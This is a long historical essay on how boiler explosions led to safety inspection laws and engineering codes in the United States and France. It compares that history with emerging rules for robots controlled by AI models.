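# How boiler explosions produced safety codes, and what that history predicts for robots run by AI models

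## Why boilers exploded, and which robots are being compared with them

A steam boiler is a closed vessel that heats water into steam under pressure. In the nineteenth century boilers drove mills, mines, ironworks, locomotives and riverboats, and one that burst could kill everybody near it. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1872) lists 1,046 explosions between 1800 and 1866, with 4,076 deaths, and includes only cases that left a record. Over about a hundred years, inspection associations, insurers, engineering societies and legislatures in the United States and Europe responded by writing rules, many of which still govern boilers.

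Companies are now putting robots run by AI models into warehouses, streets and homes. Like boilers, these robots can hurt people who had no part in building or buying them. To judge whether rules for them will develop as the boiler rules did, we need to know which accidents lead to rules, who writes them, how long they take, and whether they make the machines safer.

### Why a burst boiler is so violent

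Water boils at 100°C (212°F) at ordinary air pressure. Higher pressure raises the boiling point, so water in a closed vessel can stay liquid at much higher temperatures. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi) above the surrounding air, a modest pressure for a factory, it boils at about 170°C. In a boiler, a fire heats the water, steam collects above it, a pipe carries the steam to where it is used, and a pump replaces the water that has boiled away. The two most important safety fittings are a gauge, which shows the attendant the water level, and a safety valve, which a weight or spring holds shut until the pressure passes a set limit.

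If a boiler's shell suddenly opens, the pressure drops and some of the water, now far too hot to stay liquid, flashes into steam. Steam takes up roughly 1,600 times the room of the water it came from, according to *A Boiler* (Axtman, 1996). At 330°F (166°C), about an eighth of the water flashes, because each pound holds about 120 British thermal units (BTU) more heat than it can keep as a liquid at ordinary pressure, and boiling a pound away takes about 970. That steam still fills some 200 times the volume of the original water. Marten compared the effect to gunpowder behind a cannonball, because the water keeps making steam, and so keeps pushing, while the boiler breaks apart.

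The physics of boiler explosions has not changed. On 3 April 2017 a tank in the steam system of a St. Louis box factory lost its bottom, flew about 520 feet and fell through the roof of a linen company, where it killed three people. A worker at the factory also died. The tank supplied hot water to the factory's steam generators, so it was not strictly a boiler, but it held water at about 330°F and 100 psi and failed as a boiler does. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) gives three conditions for such an explosion: a liquid above its normal boiling point, a container whose pressure stops it boiling, and a sudden loss of that container. The pressure does not have to exceed the container's rating. This tank was rated for 150 psi and exploded well below that, so even a perfect safety valve would have stayed shut.

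Most of the heat in the tank stayed in the water and steam and did not add to the force of the blast. CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* put the heat in the tank's 510 gallons at about 700,000 BTU above that of water at outdoor conditions. At 1,800 BTU per pound, that equals the energy in nearly 400 pounds of TNT, which is far too high as a measure of the blast.

### What made the shell give way

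Marten could assign a cause to 649 of the 1,046 explosions, and warned that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong.

| Cause | Explosions | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded plates and rivets | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure, often from a wedged or overweighted safety valve | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction or late repair | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of tubes inside the boiler | 119 | 18% |
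| Low water, scale, or fire reaching plates above the water line | 114 | 18% |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 | 1% |

The main causes come out nearly level, so no single device or rule could have dealt with more than a fraction of the problem.

Low water was the popular explanation for boiler explosions. Water cools the iron that the fire heats, and a plate without water behind it softens until ordinary pressure pushes it out. Scale, the mineral crust that hard water leaves behind, has the same effect because it keeps the water off the metal. In a boiler that exploded at Dudley in 1864, three inches of scale had settled over the fire, and the half-inch plate had bulged and thinned to about a sixteenth of an inch. But Marten thought people blamed low water far too readily and condemned attendants for it almost without a hearing. An explosion at Abercarn in 1865 was officially blamed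 on low water, but the collapsed tube showed no sign of overheating and had failed because it was too weak.

Overpressure usually involved someone tampering with the safety valve. In one of Marten's cases, someone fastened three bricks to the valve's lever and lit the fires early, hoping to have plenty of steam by morning.

Corrosion weakened boilers more slowly. Two boilers at Aberaman ran for eight years on corrosive water from iron mines. People watched pits spread in the metal and judged them harmless before both boilers exploded together.

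Cracks could be harder to find than rust. Boilermakers commonly joined plates with a lap seam, overlapping the edges and riveting them. The overlap leaves the shell slightly out of round. Pressure pushes the shell toward a true circle, so the metal beside the joint bends slightly whenever the pressure changes, and in time a crack can start on a surface that the other plate covers. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for people who keep old steam engines, nobody can see these cracks and most pressure tests miss them.

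Some boilers were defective when built. Rolling mills sold brittle or badly welded plate, and when rivet holes didn't line up, workers forced them together with a steel pin, which strained the joint. Nineteenth-century engineers also proposed stranger causes, such as steam splitting into explosive gases, which experiments in the 1830s disproved.

Marten's records for the next four years, up to 1870, were better, and they list 219 explosions in Britain, with 315 deaths. Worn, corroded or burnt plates accounted for 89 of the explosions and excess pressure for only 25. Marten also sorted the cases by who might have prevented them. Makers or repairers were at fault in 95, a careful attendant could have prevented 54, and only a periodic examination would have found the fault in another 62. Marten thought such an examination would have revealed the faults in nearly all the cases. As chief engineer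 of a company that sold boiler inspection and insurance, Marten had an interest in that conclusion, but the individual cases support it, at least for corrosion. At Sheffield in 1865, a leaking seam had corroded a plate to an eighth of an inch thick in about a year and a half, and anyone who had uncovered the plate would have seen the damage.

### Margins, tests and rules

Engineers allow for weakness with a factor of safety, which is the load at which a part should break divided by the greatest load it is allowed to carry. For a thin cylinder, the bursting pressure is roughly 2 × t × S ÷ D, where t is the thickness of the plate, S the stress at which it tears, and D the diameter of the cylinder. Ignoring the riveted seams, which are weaker than the plate, a boiler 50 inches across made of quarter-inch plate that tears at 50,000 psi should burst at 2 × 0.25 × 50,000 ÷ 50, or 500 psi. If its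 owner may run it at no more than 100 psi, the factor of safety is 5. If rust then removes half the thickness, the bursting pressure falls to 250 psi and the factor to 2.5, but the pressure gauge still reads 100 psi.

A hydrostatic test can reveal lost strength. The tester fills the boiler with cold water and pumps it above its working pressure to see whether it holds. Cold water barely compresses and cannot flash into steam, so a boiler that fails the test normally leaks or splits without exploding. The test suits new boilers, where it reveals bad workmanship. But passing shows only that the boiler held that day, and Marten knew of old boilers that had withstood double their working pressure while dangerously corroded.

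The St. Louis tank is a modern example. After it leaked in 2012, a contractor cut out the middle of its corroded bottom and welded in a patch. The contractor tested the tank at 110 psi, barely above its usual operating pressure of 100 psi, and it went back into service. The CSB concluded that the repair had probably left a ring of original steel thinner than the required minimum of 0.2204 inches. That ring kept corroding and gave way in 2017.

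Inspection means that someone other than the operator examines a particular machine, usually at regular intervals. It differs from approving a design, because two boilers built from the same drawing can be in very different condition ten years later. Marten wanted boilers examined inside and out at short intervals. He also wanted brick flues wide enough for a man to crawl through, because many owners had walled their boilers in so tightly that nobody could see the plates. A duty to inspect also needs people to carry it out. St. Louis was responsible for inspecting pressure vessels, but it was short of staff, the factory had not complied with the city's rules, and no city inspector ever examined the tank.

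A standard is a written technical specification that binds nobody on its own. The *Standards & Certification FAQ* of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) explains that ASME cannot force any manufacturer or inspector to follow its standards, which become mandatory only when a contract or a regulation adopts them. A code is a set of technical rules written so that a law can adopt it. Valve Magazine's *The ASME Code Process for a Code Case* defines "code" more narrowly, as a standard that a government has already adopted or a contract requires, and ASME acknowledges that people often use the two words interchangeably. Under either name, engineers can finish a good set of rules years before any law requires boiler owners to follow it.

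### The robots

The typical factory arm repeats movements that a programmer has specified, often behind a fence. Such arms have been used for decades and already have safety standards. Embodied AI is newer, and refers to AI models that control machines in the physical world. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) say that these systems learn through perception and action, and that they are already used for package delivery, security patrols and care for the elderly. They concede that the term is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics.

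The comparison with boilers covers civilian robots, namely humanoids, delivery robots, home robots, and factory arms when a learned model chooses their movements. Many run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. Driverless taxis have a longer record on public roads and, like older factory arms, came under rules earlier.

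A boiler is dangerous because of the energy its shell holds back, and an inspector can measure the shell. A robot may strike someone or put something down in the wrong place even when all its parts work properly. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that does not understand why a full glass of milk should not go on a tilted table. An inspector could not discover this by measuring the robot's arm. One of the harder questions is how much of the boiler inspector's method would work for robots.

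Boilers and robots are more alike in the people they put at risk. Marten gave special attention to the small boilers behind kitchen grates because they killed people who could not be expected to know how the boilers were made. People with a robot at home generally can't be expected to know how it was made either.

### Counting the years and the deaths

The delay before a rule takes effect can be counted from the first known harm or from the trigger, the event that moves a rule-making body to act on a risk already known. The two counts can differ greatly. Exploding steamboat boilers were killing Americans by 1816. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law later that year. The delay was 22 years from the first known harm and a few months from the trigger.

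Neither figure is wrong, but the short one makes Congress look faster than it was. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that the Senate had already passed a bill before the *Moselle* exploded, so the disaster was only the final push. Two earlier explosions had also prompted Congress to act, though not to pass a law. The *Aetna* explosion in 1824 led to a bill that failed, and the *Helen McGregor* explosion in 1830 led to research funding. Any figure for delay therefore has to specify which action it refers to and when the count starts.

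Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881) cites a boiler insurer's records, which show that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. These counts can't show whether boilers were becoming safer without the number of boilers in use. The useful figure is an exposure rate, which is harm divided by use, such as explosions per 10,000 boilers a year or deaths per million person-miles.

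On western river steamboats, deaths from explosions rose while the death rate fell. Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' estimates of traffic and death rates gives about 30 deaths in 1825 and 256 in 1850. Travel grew 32-fold over the same period, so the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.16 deaths per million person-miles.

Single years can also mislead, because one bad explosion can dominate a year's rate, so averages over several years are more reliable. The rate was 0.08 in 1829 and 1.15 in 1830, the year of the *Helen McGregor* explosion. The average of the yearly rates fell by more than half, from 0.24 in 1825–1829 to 0.10 in 1846–1850, even though comparing 1829 alone with 1850 alone would suggest that steamboats had become twice as dangerous.

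Raw counts can also mislead when comparing types of machine. Boilers with internal flues made up 84 of the 219 British explosions, and Marten pointed out that judging by this number alone would mean condemning the Cornish and Lancashire types, which were among the favourites of the time. Deaths also depend on how many people are nearby. Colliery boilers often stood alone and killed few people when they burst, but ironworks boilers stood among the workmen, and five explosions there were enough to give a whole design a bad reputation. Robot injuries would likewise need to be measured per hour of work near people, or per mile on a pavement, and robots that work behind fences should be counted separately from those that work in kitchens.

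However, rates do not explain when rules arrive. Langlois and colleagues quote the steamboat historian Louis Hunter, who thought that the shock of individual disasters, often close to home, moved legislatures more than any calculation of relative risk. Congress responded to the *Moselle* explosion while the long-run death rate was falling.

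## American steamboats, 1816 to 1860: research, a weak law and a stronger one

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the *Washington* on 9 June 1816, during its trial run near Marietta, Ohio. The crew had gathered at the stern to haul in an anchor when the end of a boiler blew out and threw scalding water over them. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and the Ohio, and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Hunter put the deaths at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites a later recount of 2,221 for roughly the same period.

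Western boats burned cheap wood in light, high-pressure boilers. A typical boiler was 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a shell of quarter-inch wrought iron and two flues. If the iron had a tensile strength of 50,000 psi, the thin-cylinder formula implies that the shell should burst at about 595 psi. Bernhardt reports that crews usually ran these boilers at 175 to 200 psi, so the factor of safety was about 3, before allowing for seams, flues or rust. The water stood about an inch above the flues. The pumps that kept it there ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning to have steam for a quick start. Langlois and colleagues note that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks.

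Philadelphia's city council responded first. In 1817 it consulted a panel of experts, who could not say why boilers exploded but recommended a pressure test for each boiler and two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering. The council sent these recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but a boat on the lower Mississippi might pass through ten states on one trip, and no state could enforce its rules on it. The federal government was better placed to regulate these boats. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Supreme Court broke a private monopoly on New York's steamboat traffic and confirmed that Congress could regulate commerce between states. The ruling also set off a boom in boatbuilding, which increased the number of boilers in use.

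That same year the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered denying navigation papers to any boat that used high-pressure steam, but the session was nearly over, members knew little about boilers, and the bill did not pass. It might not have done much good, because up to 1832 low-pressure boilers, the usual kind in the East, had injured more people than high-pressure ones.

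### What the Franklin Institute tested

On 24 February 1830 a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* as it was leaving Memphis, and perhaps 60 people died. In May the House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out how to prevent such accidents. Ingham sent out two investigators, but boat owners refused to talk to them.

Meanwhile the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts, had formed its own committee on explosions. The institute had spent heavily on waterwheel experiments, and the committee could afford only to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper that August and offered money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy and chemistry, estimated that a list of experiments would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay. Historians usually call this the first federal grant for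 scientific research.

Bache's team built a small glass boiler with brass ends, to watch the water inside, and an iron one three feet long, set in a brick furnace. They also burst boilers in a quarry outside the city. From 1830 to about 1836, they tested the popular theories of why boilers exploded, one at a time.

Many people believed that hot iron in a boiler split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The experimenters showed that this did not happen. Another theory was that cold water pumped into a boiler full of overheated steam would flash into vapour and burst the shell. When the team tried this, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. River engineers also thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause a violent explosion. In the quarry, the team raised the pressure slowly and the boiler still exploded, so engineers could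 not rely on a sudden jump to warn them.

Low water was still dangerous. The team confirmed that iron and copper without water behind them grew weaker as they heated and cooled. Walter Johnson, the chemist who led the work on materials, found that nine pounds of red-hot iron could turn about a pound of water into steam. If a boat tipped at a landing, water drained from the boilers on the high side and left their flues bare. When the boat leveled out, the water ran back over the hot metal.

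The team also tested fusible alloys, metal mixtures that melt at a chosen temperature and let steam escape or sound an alarm. French rules had required them since 1823. The team found that steam pressure squeezed the softer metals out of the mixture, and the rest no longer melted at the intended temperature. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that let heat through but kept out the pressure.

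The Franklin Institute published its first report for the Treasury in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. Its committee recommended a system of inspection and certification, minimum standards for safety fittings and for the people who ran boilers, and penalties for breaking the rules.

Few people on the rivers read the Institute's study, which had a print run of 500 copies apart from instalments in the Institute's own journal. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, began a second study, which included long extracts from the first, and 10,000 copies went out. Bernhardt's evidence indicates that most engineers could not follow the general report even when they had it, and in 1843 the Cincinnati engineers' association had complained that scientific books on steam used language its members could not understand. It is therefore doubtful that the wider circulation made 1849 a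 turning point in popular understanding of steam, as Langlois and colleagues suggest. Some engineers did not want books at all. On the day in December 1850 when the *Knoxville* blew up at New Orleans, a boy had offered its engineer a pamphlet on explosions. According to a captain moored nearby, the engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such things.

### The *Moselle* and the Act of 1838

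President Van Buren asked Congress for a steamboat law in December 1837, and the Senate passed a bill in January. On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle*, whose captain wanted to defend its reputation as the fastest boat on the rivers, picked up a party of immigrants from a raft just above Cincinnati. Observers thought the steam looked unusually high, and one man got off in protest. As the boat pulled away, all four boilers exploded together.

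No one knew exactly how many people were aboard. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81 dead, Langlois and colleagues give 151, and Invention & Technology's estimate of more than 300 passengers with 117 survivors implies over 180. The next day Cincinnati's mayor held a meeting to demand federal action. The House finally acted, and the U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July, 73 days after the explosion.

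The Act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and their hulls every year. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each inspector $5 a visit. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not specify how he should decide. It also required owners to employ enough "experienced and skilful engineers", but did not define who qualified.

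Congress put more effort into punishment. Anyone working on a boat who caused a death through negligence or misconduct was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a civil suit against the owner, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. Engineers bitterly resented this and told Congress that it treated them as guilty until proven innocent. They had misread the law. The presumption applied to suits against owners, and a manslaughter conviction still required proof of fault.

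One clause may even have added to the danger. Whenever a boat stopped, its crew had to open the safety valve to keep the steam down, or pay a $200 fine. Bache had warned in 1831 that opening the valve by hand when the water was low could make the water foam up over the hot plates and cause an explosion.

### Why the inspections failed

Under the 1838 Act, inspectors were paid entirely by the people they inspected, and nobody checked their work. Bernhardt describes some who owed their posts to political favour, others who only glanced at the boilers, and some who collected their fees without going to the wharf. A few did climb inside the boilers, but even a careful look could miss a crack or a thin plate, and the Act did not require a hydrostatic test.

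The threat of lawsuits did little to make up for this. Many owners had too little money to be worth suing, and people brought few cases.

Congress soon heard that the law was not working. A document it printed in 1840 credited the Act with some good, but put the deaths in the past year at about 200, above the earlier average. That figure probably includes fires, collisions and accidents on other waters, since Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 74 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1839. Congress also received a bill to put two disinterested witnesses at every inspection, which suggests that some members did not fully trust the inspectors. In 1843, five years after ordering inspections, Congress told the Navy Secretary to appoint three experts to report whether the hydrostatic test was the best way to examine a boiler and what pressure limit the law should set. *A Bill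 To amend an act*, introduced in the House in January 1844, would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats, but engineers did not need a federal licence until 1852.

### The Act of 1852

Much of the pressure for a better law came from the industry. Skilled engineers wanted licences to shut out men who had trained for as little as three months and were taking their work by accepting lower wages. Western owners also supported licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have moved some of the cost of training onto the government and the engineers, and stopped owners from undercutting one another with unqualified crews. Owners on the east coast tended to oppose the bill. Alfred Guthrie and Benjamin Crawford, two engineers who lobbied in Washington, later became supervising inspectors. Guthrie had spent years investigating explosions at his own expense, often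 boarding boats as an ordinary traveller to question the engineer.

The U.S. Congress passed the new Act on 30 August 1852, after a series of explosions, fires and collisions between 1847 and 1852. The two laws compare as follows.

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed inspectors | A federal district judge, when an owner applied | The customs collector, the district judge and a supervising inspector, with the Treasury Secretary's approval |
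| Who checked their work | Nobody | Nine supervising inspectors chosen by the President |
| Who paid them | The owner, $5 a visit | The Treasury, $200 to $2,000 a year depending on the port |
| Criteria for boilers | The inspector's opinion | Rules on plate thickness, iron quality, valves, gauges and water level |
| Boiler inspections | Every six months | Every year, with extra checks between |
| Hydrostatic test | None | Every year, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
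| Pressure limit | None | 110 psi for a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful" | Examined and licensed each year by the inspectors |
| Liability | An explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence | Owner and master liable for breaches of the Act and known defects; engineers and pilots liable for their own carelessness |

The change in who paid the inspectors probably mattered as much as any of the technical rules. The statute shows that owners still bore the cost, and paid more than before, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took it over. The old law cost an owner at least $15 a year for two boiler inspections and one hull inspection, while the new one charged $20 to $35 depending on the size of the boat. But the money now went to the customs house, and an inspector who took anything extra lost his post. Inspectors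 were also barred from inspecting any boat in which they had an interest.

Inspectors could now calculate the pressure limit. They started from 110 psi for the standard 42-inch boiler and adjusted for strength, so a new 48-inch boiler made of the same quarter-inch plate could carry about 96 psi. The test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure and could not exceed 165 psi, so no high-pressure boiler could work above 110 psi. That limit gave the standard shell a factor of safety of 5.4, based on the earlier estimate that it would burst at 595 psi and again ignoring the seams.

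It is much less clear that crews obeyed the limit. Bernhardt gives the legal maximum as 150 psi, which does not match the statute, but also cites 1853 letters in which inspectors seemed content if they could hold boats to 170. The test could still weed out the weakest boilers, but a boiler that passed at 165 psi and then ran at 170 had no tested safety margin.

Engineers openly fought one of the Act's requirements, fusible alloy on the flues. The Treasury promoted a device by the inventor Cadwallader Evans, based on Bache's idea of sealing the alloy in a tube, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried it. Engineers called it a nuisance and a humbug, and many disliked any fitting that took control of the boiler away from them. In 1859 the government prosecuted one engineer for interfering with the device, and by the early 1860s it had gone out of use.

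In its first three months, the inspection board at Louisville certified 72 vessels and licensed 263 engineers and assistants. But the Steamboat Act of 1852 applied only to boats carrying passengers, and exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers. Inspectors could limit how many passengers a boat carried on longer trips, but in 1865 the *Sultana*, certified for 376 people, exploded with about 2,300 aboard, killing more than 1,500, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

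The main provisions took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. This was 36 years after the *Washington* explosion, about 16 years after the Franklin Institute's recommendations and nearly 15 years after the *Moselle* explosion.

### Whether the laws made steamboats safer

The standard history is John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Burke argues that boat owners left to themselves failed to keep passengers safe, and that mounting deaths and pressure from scientists and engineers wore down the belief that self-interest would protect the public. Congress then learned to regulate, passing a weak law in 1838 and an effective one in 1852. White disagrees about the cause, arguing that Americans feared sudden, random death and had not changed their minds about government.

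Langlois and colleagues question whether the unregulated system was failing. Explosions and deaths per person-mile were falling long before there was an effective law, which they attribute partly to builders learning from experience. Around 1850 builders replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, began using glass gauges that stayed clear enough to read, and fitted more boats with a "doctor" pump, which had its own power and could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped at a landing. Langlois and colleagues also point to changes in ownership. Single owners held 19% of western boats in 1830 and 27% in 1860, while the share held by groups of more than four fell from 24% to 14%. A single owner has more reason to supervise the crew than five or six who split the profits.

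To separate the effect of the laws from this general improvement, the paper uses a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The outcome is the natural logarithm of explosions per million person-miles in each year from 1825 to 1860. The factors are the year, the boats' average age, how crowded they were, and a marker set to 1 for 1853 to 1860 and 0 before. The marker's coefficient is −1.049. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means that the explosion rate after the 1852 Act was e to the power −1.049, or about 0.35, times the earlier rate with the other factors held constant, a reduction of about 65%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 34% to 81%. For deaths, the coefficient is −1.755, a reduction of about 83%.

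The same regression has the explosion rate falling by about 16% a year regardless of the law, partly offset by more crowded boats.

Langlois and colleagues then projected the pre-law pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. The table gives their rates per billion person-miles.

| Year | Actual explosions | Expected without the Act | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 77% |
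| 1854 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 47% |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 61% |
| 1856 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 75% |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 68% |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 48% |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 42% |

(The actual rates come from the paper's main yearly series. Its comparison table has slightly higher figures for 1854 and 1856, which do not fit its own traffic estimates.)

Multiplied by each year's traffic, these rates come to 47 explosions over the eight years, some 80 fewer than the roughly 131 expected without the law. The gap was narrowing, because the projected rate without any law had fallen to 3.7 by 1860. The Act therefore partly brought forward improvements that were already coming.

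The 65% estimate is tentative. The paper is a first draft from 1994, and it covers few years after the law. Its separate regression for the later period uses only nine, including 1852, when the Act's main provisions were not yet in force. The new pumps and gauges were also spreading just before the law, and with so few years of data, the law's estimated effect could easily include theirs. The economists also tested other start dates for the law's effect. Using 1848 or 1850 produced no significant drop, and using 1854 or 1856 produced a smaller drop than 1852. These results support 1852 as the date of the drop but cannot rule out the pumps and gauges as a cause.

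They also ran a Chow test, which checks whether separate regressions for the years before and after the law fit the data better than a single regression by more than chance would likely explain. They reported a statistic of 5.31, above the threshold of 2.71, but their printed formula subtracts a number it should add. Correcting the formula gives about 3.9, which is still above the threshold. Something about steamboat safety therefore changed around 1852, but the test does not show what.

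The finding on the 1838 Act deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Langlois and colleagues say that a marker for the law was never statistically significant, but they do not print the regression. In their own yearly figures, the explosion rate averaged 23 per billion person-miles from 1834 to 1838 and 10 from 1839 to 1843. But the rate had swung as widely before there was any federal law, more than doubling in 1833 from about 10 in 1831 and 1832. The accounts of idle inspectors also make a large effect hard to believe. Even so, the evidence shows only that nobody has detected an effect of the Act, not that it had none.

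The Institute's report reached few of the people who ran boilers. Its recommendations probably did more good once Congress had written minimum standards into the 1852 Act and paid inspectors to enforce them. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their numbers do not support this because they never measure the effect of the research.

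## State rules in France, insurers in Britain and inspection associations in Germany

Americans waited 36 years after their first deadly steamboat explosion for an effective boiler law. France had national rules in October 1823, before any steam boiler had caused an accident there, as the historian Fressoz recounts in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. Britain had many more boilers than France but made no rules for industrial boilers on land until the start of the twentieth century. British owners and insurers inspected boilers themselves, and German owners later did the same with official backing.

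### Why France acted early

High-pressure boilers reached France from Britain in 1815. In the early 1820s France had only about 200 steam engines, so new rules affected few owners, much as rules for humanoid robots would today. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament first considered regulating them in 1817. Applying a standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have given their owners an advantage over newcomers.

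The pressure to act came from a quarrel in Paris. Industrialists wanted to work close to their customers, and householders feared for their safety and the value of their property. In March 1822, after newspapers had reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister, Corbière, banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling. Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, points out that this amounted to banning them from cities. (Fressoz's later paper dates the ban to 1823, but Paris officials were already arguing about it in the summer of 1822.)

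The city's health council refused to apply the ban. Anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by loading its safety valve, so the council thought the ban threatened every steam engine in Paris. High-pressure engines also did two or three times as much work for the same coal, which meant less smoke. The council tried licensing one boiler on the owner's promise to stay below two atmospheres, but the prefect of police would not accept this and wrote that safety had to be found "in the very construction of the apparatus".

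Corbière gave way and asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution. In April 1823 its committee, which included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère, proposed a second safety valve out of the workers' reach and two plates of fusible alloy. A British parliamentary committee had already suggested the locked valve in 1817, and the Paris health council had suggested fusible plates in 1819 after a pressure cooker exploded.

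A similar quarrel led to rules for gasometers, the tanks that stored lighting gas. The engineer Antoine Pauwels had built one in Paris ten times the size of any in London, and influential neighbours wanted it removed. The Academy based some of its precautions on Pauwels's tank, and the rules of 1824 set no limit on size. Fressoz concludes that the standards protected industrialists from their neighbours' objections as well as protecting the neighbours.

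The boiler rules support that reading, because they replaced the 70-metre ban with a gap of two metres and a thick wall. Louis XVIII's *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* (1823) applied to engines working above two atmospheres. (One atmosphere, the ordinary pressure of the air, is 14.7 psi.) Its main requirements were these:

- The owner needed a permit and had to declare the working pressure.
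- Every boiler had to pass a hydrostatic test at five times its working pressure before sale, and an engineer then stamped the working pressure on it.
- It needed two safety valves, each able to release the steam alone. One sat under a locked grille, and the owner kept the key.
- Its two fusible plates had to melt or soften at 10°C and 20°C above the temperature that matched the stamped pressure.
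- The boiler room had to have at least 27 times the boiler's volume and large windows that opened outward, with no home or workshop above it. A wall at least a metre thick had to separate it from neighbouring houses.

State mining engineers had to check at least once a year that owners were following the rules, and to press for the removal of boilers that had become dangerous. An official instruction for owners and stokers, issued in 1824, asked for sober, attentive stokers and recommended putting potatoes in the boiler to stop scale from hardening.

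### The thickness formula

In May 1828 the government reduced the test for boilers of wrought iron or rolled copper to three times the working pressure. Officials worried that makers would respond with thinner plates, which a test could weaken without visibly breaking. A circular that year therefore set a minimum thickness, using what Fressoz believes was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object:

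t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts 1 because the outside air pushes back on the shell at one atmosphere. A boiler 100 cm across and working at 5 atmospheres needed a thickness of 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3, or 10.2 mm (about 0.4 inches). Entering the diameter in millimetres would wrongly give 75 mm.

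The thin-cylinder formula shows how cautious this was. If the iron tears at 50,000 psi, and ignoring the seams, the 100 cm boiler should burst at about 1,020 psi, which is 17 times its working pressure of 59 psi above the atmosphere. Fressoz puts the intended factor of safety at ten. The fixed 3 mm accounts for part of the difference, and officials also allowed for poor metal because they refused to rely on the makers' grades of iron. A 42-inch American steamboat boiler working at 110 psi would have needed about 17.4 mm of iron in France. The American Act of 1852 required a quarter of an inch, or 6.35 mm.

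The extra metal was an allowance for wear, because the mining administration wanted boilers that could still pass the test after long use. The metal also partly substituted for inspection, since the administration's engineers came only once a year and looked only at the outside. The 100 cm boiler could lose half its thickness to rust and still have a factor of safety of almost 9.

### Criticism, repeal and the water-tube boiler

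Boilermakers were outraged at the waste of metal. The Société industrielle de Mulhouse, an influential society of manufacturers in Alsace, refused to apply the rules strictly. It argued that locking away the second valve was dangerous because nobody could check whether it had stuck. Enginemen disliked the locked valve and the fusible plates because these devices took control of the boiler away from them. American steamboat engineers later made the same complaint about their own alloy device.

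An 1830 manual from the École centrale, an engineering school, objected that the rules gave legal protection to owners who complied, although most accidents came from poor maintenance. But many owners did not comply. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin reported that only four of the department's 20 boilers had the required fusible plates. Such breaches were so common that judges would not convict an owner for them alone.

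Mining engineers also had a reason to blame workers when a boiler exploded, because a worn-out boiler reflected badly on their supervision. They attributed about a third of explosions to workers' mistakes, while English inspecting bodies in the 1850s attributed one in ten. Fressoz takes this gap as a sign of bias. The true gap may be smaller, because a careful attendant could have prevented about a quarter of the British explosions of 1866 to 1870, by Marten's count.

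It is hard to tell whether the French rules prevented explosions. France recorded 58 between 1827 and 1848, or about 2.6 a year. Around 1838 French industry had some 3,000 steam engines, so the rate was very roughly 9 explosions per 10,000 engines a year. Britain had no census of its engines, so there is no reliable British rate from those decades for comparison.

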